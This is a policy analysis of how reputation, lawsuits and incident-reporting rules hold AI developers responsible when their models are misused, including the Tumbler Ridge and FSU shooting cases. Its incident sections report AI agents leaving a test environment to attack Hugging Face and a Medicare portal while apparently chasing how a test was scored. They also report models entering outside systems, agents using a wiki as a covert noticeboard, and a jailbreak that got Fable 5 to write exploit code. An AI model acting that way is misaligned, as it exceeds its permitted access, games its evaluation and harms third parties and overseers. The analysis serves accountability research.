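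In the filing, Anthropic warned that a serious incident with any advanced model, including a competitor's, "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and bring sweeping regulation. If its managers believe this, they expect harm to the company from some incidents that their own safeguards could not have prevented. Tirole's model of collective reputation describes this situation.

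### OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI attracted much more official attention when its agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It paused some of its training in August and again in September. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI faced a hearing in Australia.

Not all of these losses are reputational. A company whose agents have left their test environment has to stop them whether or not the public knows, so OpenAI might have paused training even if it could have kept the intrusions secret. There is also no sign that customers left. thezvi thinks Anthropic did worse than OpenAI in the third quarter, when the public learned what OpenAI's agents had done.

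Neither certainty about the model nor the amount of harm explains the stronger official reaction. OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, but Anthropic was equally open about GTG-1002 and effectively confirmed the Mexican case. By Gambit's account, the Mexican attacker took far more data than anyone has reported missing from Hugging Face or Medicare.

A better explanation is that there was no outside culprit. When Chinese spies misuse Claude, a senator can be angry with China. Nobody outside OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so only OpenAI could be questioned. People may also have been frightened more by the behaviour than by the damage, since about 700 agents joined an attack that no human had ordered. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem, which makes the two companies harder to compare cleanly. In July it disclosed that Claude models had entered three outside organisations'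 systems during badly configured tests.

However, developers can be blamed even when there is someone else to blame. OpenAI's most serious legal trouble comes from two shootings in which the attacker is known or the police have charged a suspect.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, then five pupils and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account after its safety systems flagged it in June 2025, but she opened a second one.

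OpenAI had considered telling the police after the first account was flagged. It decided that the attacker's activity fell short of its "imminent and credible" threshold, according to CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026). That report covers the suit filed in March by the family of Maya Gebala, whom the attacker critically injured. Days after Sam Altman's apology, lawyers for several families filed six suits in a federal court in San Francisco. One complaint alleges that OpenAI's safety team urged managers to contact the authorities, but the managers chose only to close the account, according to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*.

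British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI in California on 21 September over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had also refused to give it the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province was certain enough of the model's involvement to sue, but could not get the evidence from OpenAI that would show how much that involvement mattered.

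OpenAI told Engadget that it had strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats of violence, and that it had become better at detecting banned users who return. The publicity had exposed failures in both areas. This is the clearest case of a developer changing its conduct after being named, although the changes came after the deaths, and OpenAI also had to consider lawsuits and Canadian officials.

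Most of the anger is about OpenAI not passing on what it knew. The families also blame the design of ChatGPT, which they say reflected the attacker's feelings back to her and helped her plan, but the story spread because staff had seen the warning signs. This gives developers a reason not to screen conversations, since a company that had never screened them would not have had to explain why it didn't pass on a warning. OpenAI instead promised to screen better, perhaps because a company that stopped screening after such a tragedy would face worse anger if anyone found out.

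### Florida State University

The shooting at Florida State University in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025 killed two people and injured several others. OpenAI says that later that month it found an account it believed belonged to the accused, Phoenix Ikner, and gave the information to the police unprompted. The public heard about it almost a year later, when a local television station, WCTV, reported on the chat logs.

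WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026) describes the logs. Ikner had asked ChatGPT what hours the student union was crowded, and minutes before the attack he asked a question about his gun, which it answered. OpenAI and the police had known about the account since soon after the shooting, but the company had suffered no known damage from the case until the logs came out.

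Soon after the logs became public, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an inquiry in April 2026 and turned it into a criminal investigation within two weeks (Wood, 2026, *Florida AG Uthmeier launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT, OpenAI*). The state sued OpenAI on 1 June. In September he called for criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*). Later that month he asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). If a judge granted that request in full, it would cost OpenAI far more than any award of damages.

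It would be wrong to attribute all the effects of Florida's actions to one set of chat logs, because the shooting gave officials a concrete case for campaigns they might have wanted to run anyway. Uthmeier's inquiry also covers suicide and child sexual abuse material. In WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*, Congressman Jimmy Patronis cites the case as a reason to repeal Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

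Survivors and bereaved families have sued as well. One survivor's federal suit names OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, reports Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. OpenAI has answered these suits with several arguments:

- Chatbots are not liable when someone makes criminal use of factual information, and ChatGPT is not a product at all, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The second point matters because US law can hold the maker of a defective product liable even if it was careful, whereas people who sue over a service usually have to prove carelessness.
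- The company could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as summarised in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
- The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also came up. Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, reports the reply of a woman whose husband died in the attack.

The parties agree that the accused used ChatGPT but disagree about duty and causal contribution. OpenAI would also struggle to argue in the Tumbler Ridge case that it could not have known, because it had closed the attacker's account eight months before the attack.

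The families have not won anything yet. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI renewed its request for dismissal on 25 November 2026. Ikner's trial is due to begin in June 2027, and his lawyers have asked for everything the state has gathered in its cases against OpenAI, including anything that might affect his guilt or sentence. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. The defence may want to argue that the chatbot shares the blame, and the logs would then be discussed in public again.

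Separate incidents can also appear in the same complaint. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to children. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) reports that officials also cited both shootings and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, though RadarOnline is a celebrity news site and its account deserves some caution. An incident that seems to cause a developer little loss on its own may later help to show a pattern. The expected-loss formula misses this because it treats incidents as independent.

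### Fable 5, a cost without an attack

Anthropic's most abrupt loss came from a government order, not from anyone's misuse of its models. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

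Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, had set this off. Its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon and at least five other companies called officials over the following hours, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call had given the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

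It is doubtful that the finding justified the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including its own and competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access or fixing the problem. Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms over military use, so the administration might have handled the same finding about another company's model more quietly, perhaps with a phone call.

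The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic has not said what the interruption cost. Assuming its sales were running at $50 billion a year, the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, and no customer switched to an older Claude model, 18 days without them would have cost about $250 million. The real loss was probably smaller because older models stayed available, but the indirect costs may be larger. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. It promised the government early access to new models and to its misuse reports, along with a share of its computing capacity. Bove notes that investors considering the listing now had to allow for the chance that officials would switch off the company's models again.

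This case matters to the argument from reputation because nobody had to trace anything. Amazon's researchers knew which model they were testing, and Anthropic could repeat the test. Like the GAO's trials of four chatbots, the demonstration skipped the steps at which tracing fails for most real attacks. It led to a new safeguard in under three weeks. However, the punishment fell on the developer with the strongest model, which was not necessarily the most careless developer. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Developers might respond by being more careful, or by keeping their models just below that bar.

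### Data breaches and faulty software

The standard way to measure what bad news costs a listed company is an event study. Economists compare the company's share price in the days around the news with the price they would expect from the movement of the whole market. The difference estimates what investors think the news will cost. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares when these events happened, so nobody can do this for them directly.

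*What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) studied companies that hackers had broken into. When the hackers took customers' financial information, the companies' shares fell by about 1% over three days. Other attacks had little effect. Large companies and retailers also saw weaker sales growth after losing such data, and boards responded by cutting chief executives' bonuses and tightening risk management. This suggests that blame can change behaviour inside a company even when its share price falls only modestly.

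Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and 1% of that is nearly $10 billion, five times the figure used in the expected-loss calculation. But the companies in the study had lost their own customers' data, while in a typical AI misuse case the developer's customers lose nothing. The results for attacks that didn't harm customers are therefore probably the better guide.

Software makers are a closer match to AI developers, since criminals exploit flaws in their products too. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a software company lost about 0.6% of its market value when somebody announced a flaw in one of its products, and more if it had no fix ready. Investors seem to care about how a company responds, as officials did when Anthropic disputed the Fable 5 report before it had a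 new filter. The match is still imperfect, though, because a software flaw endangers the people who bought the software.

### Tylenol and Remington

In the autumn of 1982 someone poisoned bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. Police never charged anyone with the murders. Johnson & Johnson, which owned the brand, had done nothing wrong by the standards of the time, but Tylenol's share of the US painkiller market fell from roughly 35% to under 10% within weeks. The company recalled about 31 million bottles, at a cost of more than $100 million, and brought the product back in packaging that showed whether anyone had opened it. Tylenol recovered most of its market share within about a year. Mark Mitchell's *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (1989) estimated the damage to the brand at more than $1 billion.

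Customers stopped buying Tylenol because they were afraid of being poisoned, regardless of whom they blamed, and they returned when new packaging removed the danger. A company that uses Claude to write software has no such fear when it reads that spies used Claude against someone else. Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales are consistent with this.

The gun industry is closer to AI in this respect. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a rifle sold under the Bushmaster brand, which belonged to the group later named Remington. Nobody doubted which product he had used. Within days the group's owner, the investment company Cerberus, announced that it would sell the business, after a large pension fund for Californian teachers began reviewing its investment. Cerberus found no buyer at an acceptable price. The group's customers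 were not the victims, and the publicity prompted them to buy guns before any new restrictions, so its sales rose by about a third in 2013.

US law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products. The families of nine victims of the Sandy Hook shooting got around this by suing Remington over how it had advertised the rifle used in the attack. Connecticut's Supreme Court allowed that claim to proceed in 2019, and in 2022 the company's insurers agreed to pay $73 million. By then Remington had gone bankrupt twice, mostly because of debt and falling sales.

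### When the maker of a misused product takes the blame

In the Remington case, the court let the families proceed because of something the company itself had done, and most of the blame aimed at AI developers also concerns their own conduct. The families from Tumbler Ridge point to an account that OpenAI closed without calling the police. OpenAI had built the intruder at Hugging Face and was supposed to be containing it. Officials said that Anthropic had been too relaxed about a jailbreak. When the public evidence shows only that a criminal used a well-known model, the developer can blame the criminal, and so far its customers have accepted that.

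The consequences for a developer also depend on who the victims are. Parents of murdered children speak in public, go to court and get the attention of politicians, which hacked companies and agencies seldom do. This may be why two shootings have caused more legal trouble for OpenAI than thefts from dozens of organisations have for Anthropic. Deaths also attract more attention than stolen files, but severity alone would not explain why OpenAI's conduct in Florida drew almost no public criticism for a year and then a criminal investigation within weeks of the logs coming out.

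If this is right, naming the model behind an attack like the one on the DWP would not by itself do much damage to its developer. That would change if the session logs showed that the developer had flagged the attackers' account weeks earlier and left it open, or that the model had refused and then complied when asked again. A fingerprint of the model's writing style could not show either. The British government also buys AI services itself and could stop buying them from that developer.

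## Rules and tools that would make a model's use easier to prove

The evidence most likely to hurt a developer, such as a log in which its model refuses a request and then complies, is usually on the developer's own servers. California and the European Union now require developers to report some incidents to a public authority, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These duties could help outsiders learn which model an attacker used and help make that public.

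### What developers have to report

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) shares most of its definitions with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). Both laws apply to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and require developers to report a "critical safety incident".

For a customer's misuse, the relevant kind of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

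- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An attack by a customer who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help therefore counts if it is large enough. The anthrax letters of 2001 harmed 22 people, so a similar attack would not count unless property damage passed $1 billion. A lawyer might be able to argue from the wording, however, that a smaller attack counts if it could have harmed more than 50 people. Hacking rarely counts. For example, people directed the GTG-1002 campaign, the Mexican breaches and the Aur0ra attacks, so developers probably would not have had to report them, whatever the damage.

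Both laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form. OpenAI made a similar argument in its defence after the Las Vegas explosion. A developer must warn an authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death, but only if the danger comes from a critical safety incident. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account to the police.

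The EU's rules are much broader. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the voluntary code that sets out the details. Developers who sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach or a death if their model "directly or indirectly" led to it, or if they think that reasonably likely. The code has no 50-victim minimum and does not exempt attacks that people direct, so it covers misuse by customers.

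| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a customer's misuse count? | Only harm on a very large scale, and hacking only without human oversight | Same as California | Yes, if the harm is serious |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
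| What does the public see? | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | Nothing, unless someone chooses to publish |

The state laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. If California's office reviews only two or three incidents a year, journalists may be able to match its summary to a news story, but they will not get a document that proves the match. The EU report is the most useful to an investigator because it must name the model and describe the evidence of its involvement, and the final version must explain which safeguards failed. The code requires developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model assessments, but not of incidents.

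Some news still gets out through journalists. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard, but would not say when. According to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's break-ins by the companies' own models before the public knew. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". A company can therefore get bad publicity for failing to report, even though the reports stay confidential.

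Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, damage to health and property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but does not mention cyberattacks. The code does, but Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and a developer that has not signed could argue that a data theft was not serious enough to report.

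New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law defines a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million, so the first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine developers €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). In the same article, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

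Enforcement depends on someone noticing that a report is missing. In California and New York, members of the public may report incidents, but state offices do not have to review these reports. The EU's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a hacked hospital could not use it to complain that a developer had failed to report. A company that builds its product on someone else's model, as Cursor does, can complain through a separate channel.

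Every deadline depends on what the developer knows. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU's when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. New York's starts a little earlier, once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief". The code tries to prevent wilful ignorance by having developers check police reports, news stories and incident databases. But a developer that has deleted its session logs may read about an attack and have no records to connect it with.

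### Keeping logs and identifying customers

A law could require developers to keep session logs for a minimum period, say six months. This would help investigators identify the model when a victim discovers an attack late, and give them proof to publish. None of the three sets of rules does this for ordinary sessions. The EU code requires developers to keep documents about a serious incident for at least five years, but only after they have recognised one. By then useful evidence may be gone. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* relays the Commission's view that early signs of an incident are often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost".

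The privacy objection to keeping session logs is strong. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and a stored conversation can leak or come out in a lawsuit. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep customers' data for six months to two years, because it interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary. That directive covered only who had contacted whom and when, while a rule for session logs would cover the words themselves.

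In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users, and the obligation ended that September. The order exempted business customers with zero-retention contracts. The chikungunya platform used such contracts to hide its users' requests, so a six-month retention rule with the same exemption would be easy to evade. Without the exemption, hospitals and law firms might have to stop using hosted models for confidential work.

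As a compromise, developers could delete the text of each command after a few weeks but keep its hash, the time and the model's version. A victim that found an unusual command in its records could send it to the developer, which would hash it and look for a match. This would confirm which model had written the command without anyone storing the conversation. The match would fail if the harness had changed even one character of the command, and it would be useless for common commands that thousands of users run. It also would not show what the attacker had asked for, which is the most important evidence for assigning blame.

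Since 2025 OpenAI has required some business customers to show government identification before using its most advanced models. Such identity checks mainly help to find the attacker, because the developer of a hosted model already knows which model answered a request. They also help to identify the model when police have a suspect but no device. Police could then ask each developer whether that person had an account, much as OpenAI itself found an account it believed belonged to the accused in the Florida State University shooting.

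Identity checks on account owners would often identify the wrong person, because attackers would keep using stolen keys and resold accounts. The checks also burden people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist researching an extremist group, and create another store of passport records for criminals to steal.

Letting police search for every conversation about a pathogen would produce false alarms and expose innocent people's questions. After a hacking attack, police could instead ask developers for sessions between two dates that contain the victim's network address. Few uninvolved users would have typed that address, so the search would resemble the Denver warrant for people who had looked up a single house. Police could not rely on this kind of request after a poisoning, because the attacker's questions need not mention the victim.

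### Outside investigators and common standards

Even a complete log proves little to the public if only the developer has read it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. With white-box access, investigators have the model's files and training data. With grey-box access, they have the logs, prompts and records of the model's tool use, but not the model itself. With black-box access, they can see only the model's inputs and outputs unless the developer helps.

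Their example is a financial adviser's AI agent that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can test whether bad training data caused this, and the firm that deployed the agent can compare its logs and prompts. An outside regulator has to infer the cause from the agent's behaviour, with much less confidence. The victim of a hacking attack is worse off than the regulator because it cannot even question the model.

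The Hugging Face investigation shows how better access can change the explanation of an attack. On 10 August, Help Net Security described the intruder as hunting for test answers. METR, which had read the agents' reasoning, reported on 26 August that they seemed mainly to have been trying to work out how the test was scored. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own report the same day. Readers could therefore compare outside accounts with OpenAI's, which was not possible for GTG-1002.

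OpenAI had agreed to let the investigators in, but a developer facing a more damaging story might refuse. The sessions also came from OpenAI's own agents, so no customer's privacy was at stake. A law could create a permanent investigator with the right to demand records, modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and publishes its findings. The investigator's findings could make the public proof credible. They could also show what the developer had known, which could affect whether the public blames it. But an intrusion, unlike a plane crash, may go unnoticed, and then no investigation would begin.

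The EU already has some of these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about how developers monitor models in use. The Commission can also run its own evaluations of models. These powers are for checking whether developers comply with the Act, so the public may learn the result only if the Commission announces it.

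Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that developers have no standard way to hand evidence to outsiders, who cannot reliably confirm which version of a model they are dealing with. Digital signatures could help with both problems. The developer would attach a code to each answer, covering its text, the time and the model's version. Only the developer's secret key could produce the code, but anyone could check it with a matching public key. A reseller could then no longer pass off a cheap model's answers as Claude's, and a log found on an attacker's server would be much harder to forge.

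Signatures on a model's answers would make recovered files stronger evidence, but they would rarely reach the victim, who receives the command and not the signed answer. The attacker could also delete the signatures. A valid signature shows that a developer's model wrote a text, but not that anyone used the text in an attack, so someone who wanted to embarrass the company could generate malicious code and leave it for researchers to find.

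Another proposal would require developers to tell victims what they have seen. None of the three sets of rules requires this, although the EU report must identify the victim to the authorities. A developer that found an intrusion in its logs could send the target the times, network addresses and commands. The target could then look for them in its own records and might learn for the first time that an attacker had used AI. Some warnings would be false, because models generate reports of break-ins that never happened. Developers might also fear being sued by the organisations they warn. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed a similar fear by protecting companies from lawsuits over threat information they shared in the prescribed way. Victims could still keep the warnings secret, as the Aur0ra victims did with their breaches.

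Investigators could also agree on how to grade evidence about the model, separately from evidence about the attacker. The highest grade could go to a developer's session that matches the victim's records, and the next to a recovered log that the developer has confirmed. An unconfirmed log would rank lower, and a name or writing style found at the target lower still. Reporters could then print the grade beside the model's name. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, list the traces that AI systems leave, from training data to users' devices, and find that investigators have no established technique for analysing many of them. A grade for such a trace would be little more than an opinion, and a security company might grade its own evidence too generously.

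### Identification at the target

The honeypots that Pasquini and colleagues built could let a defender identify the attacking model without the developer's help, if the attacker visits them. A small hospital has little reason to maintain a decoy to protect an AI company's rivals from false suspicion. A national agency such as the NCSC, or a security company with many clients, would be a more natural operator. Pasquini and colleagues designed the decoys as centrally managed services and published the code, so one operator could run them on many networks and notice when the same model appears on several.

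The operator would also have to choose what the decoys ask for. Pasquini and colleagues give each request a score between 0 and 1 for how differently models respond to it. Suppose one model tries the username "admin" 80% of the time and "root" 20%, while another tries each half the time. The score is half the sum of the differences between these probabilities:

½ × (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3

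Someone guessing between the two models from a single login would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A paragraph written by the agent usually reveals more than a username, so the best decoys get the agent to write an explanation.

Attackers can tell the agent to lie about its name, and they can study the published code to learn to recognize the decoys. A more aggressive method plants booby-trapped files that run the defender's code on the attacker's machine when the agent opens them. This yields stronger evidence, but Pasquini and colleagues consider it unsuitable for general use because it can amount to hacking back. It could also damage an innocent person's computer, since attackers often work from hijacked machines.

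Agent identifiers are meant for honest agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers showing that an AI system is involved and possibly who deployed it. An identifier is easy to fake unless it is signed. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses websites for users, already signs its requests so that sites can confirm where they come from.

The DseWiki case shows that even a plain label can be useful. According to ABC Color, four researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 of the site's pages between 11 May and 2 July, and attributed them to 3,103 agents that had identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The labels let outsiders connect the activity to a developer, publish the finding and get a response from the Commission. Without the labels, they might have seen only many strange edits.

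A developer can sign only the requests that leave its own computers. When an attacker runs ARTEX or Claude Code on his own server, the requests leave from that server, so he decides whether they carry a label. Websites could refuse all unlabelled agents, but an attacker's harness can imitate an ordinary browser. A missing label would therefore be no evidence of who sent a request. Signed labels would mainly protect developers from attackers who falsely use a famous model's name.

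### How blame can discourage monitoring

Most of these measures make evidence easier to find, and developers control how much evidence exists. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, examines companies that are liable for their employees' crimes no matter how hard they try to prevent them. Monitoring employees deters some crimes but also helps the government discover and prove the rest. If the second effect is larger, a company reduces its expected penalties by monitoring less.

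Suppose attackers use a developer's model 20 times a year, outsiders can prove the model was used in 5% of cases, and each proven case costs the developer $10 million. The developer then expects to lose $10 million a year. Screening users' sessions would stop five of the 20 attacks, but the records it creates would raise the chance of proof to 10%. The developer would then expect 1.5 proven cases a year and lose $15 million, which is $5 million more than without screening, even before it pays for the screening. Screening reduces its expected loss only if the chance of proof stays below about 6.7%.

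The example assumes that the audience blames a careful developer as much as a careless one. In practice, screening can also earn a developer credit, as Anthropic's reports did with some critics. But Tumbler Ridge suggests that people may blame a developer more when its screening worked and it did not act on the warning. Developers therefore have an incentive to look less, though its strength depends on how people treat companies that find problems.

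One remedy is to reduce the penalty for those who report, and Arlen considered several rules that would protect a company from some of the consequences of investigating itself. In aviation, US pilots can report a mistake to a NASA programme that removes their names. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives its penalties, except for accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. The Commission takes a smaller step by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice.

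In the example, halving the cost of a proven case for developers that screen and report would lower the expected loss to $7.5 million. Screening would then be worthwhile if it cost less than $2.5 million a year. But while a law can halve a fine or block a lawsuit, it cannot halve the anger of customers or newspaper readers. The surest way to protect a developer's reputation is to keep its report secret, as California and New York do. These states have in effect given up reputational pressure in return for better-informed officials, who would have to deter developers themselves.

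The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its crash reports, but the law bars people from using its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A similar rule for AI would let the public learn what a developer did while sparing the developer part of the legal cost. Victims would still have to prove their case with other evidence, which they might find unfair if the best evidence was in the report.

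The other remedy is to require every developer to keep its logs for six months and let investigators search them. The chance of proof in the example might then be 10% whether or not the developer screened. The developer would expect to lose $20 million a year without screening and $15 million with it, so screening would save it $5 million a year instead of costing it $5 million. A retention rule would therefore encourage screening as well as help solve individual cases. Inspectors could also check fairly easily whether a company had kept its logs, but they would struggle to judge whether it had searched them thoroughly enough.

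Employees can reveal what inspectors miss. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports from people who work with general-purpose model developers, and according to Help Net Security, the office can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. California also protects certain employees who report serious risks. A manager who tells staff to stop looking for misuse risks having one of them report the instruction, which would look worse than the misuse itself.

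### Open-weight models on private computers

The rules about records do not help when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, because the developer has no records to keep or hand over. The EU's reporting duty does apply to open-weight models with systemic risk, but the developer would learn of an attack from the news. The American laws do not cover smaller models, although California encourages developers to report incidents involving them.

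Rules for cloud companies can help identify attackers who download a model and run it on a rented server. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A company could then tell police who had rented a server, and might be able to preserve the disk with the model on it. But cloud companies normally can't see which model a customer is running, and an attacker can rent from a company abroad or use hijacked machines.

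Developers could also put a recognisable mark in the model itself. Staeves and colleagues describe models that have memorised an artificial piece of data, which an investigator can retrieve by asking the right question. This could link a renamed copy to the developer that trained the original. However, the investigator needs a copy of the attacker's model, and someone who has retrained a model to remove its safeguards may be able to remove the mark too.

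Under the EU code, a person who modifies a model can become responsible for the modification. This helps against a company that sells an altered model under its own name, but not against a stranger who uploads one under a pseudonym. Governments could stop developers from publishing the files of future models, but they could not recall copies that people have already downloaded, and the ban would considerably harm researchers and small companies that depend on such files.
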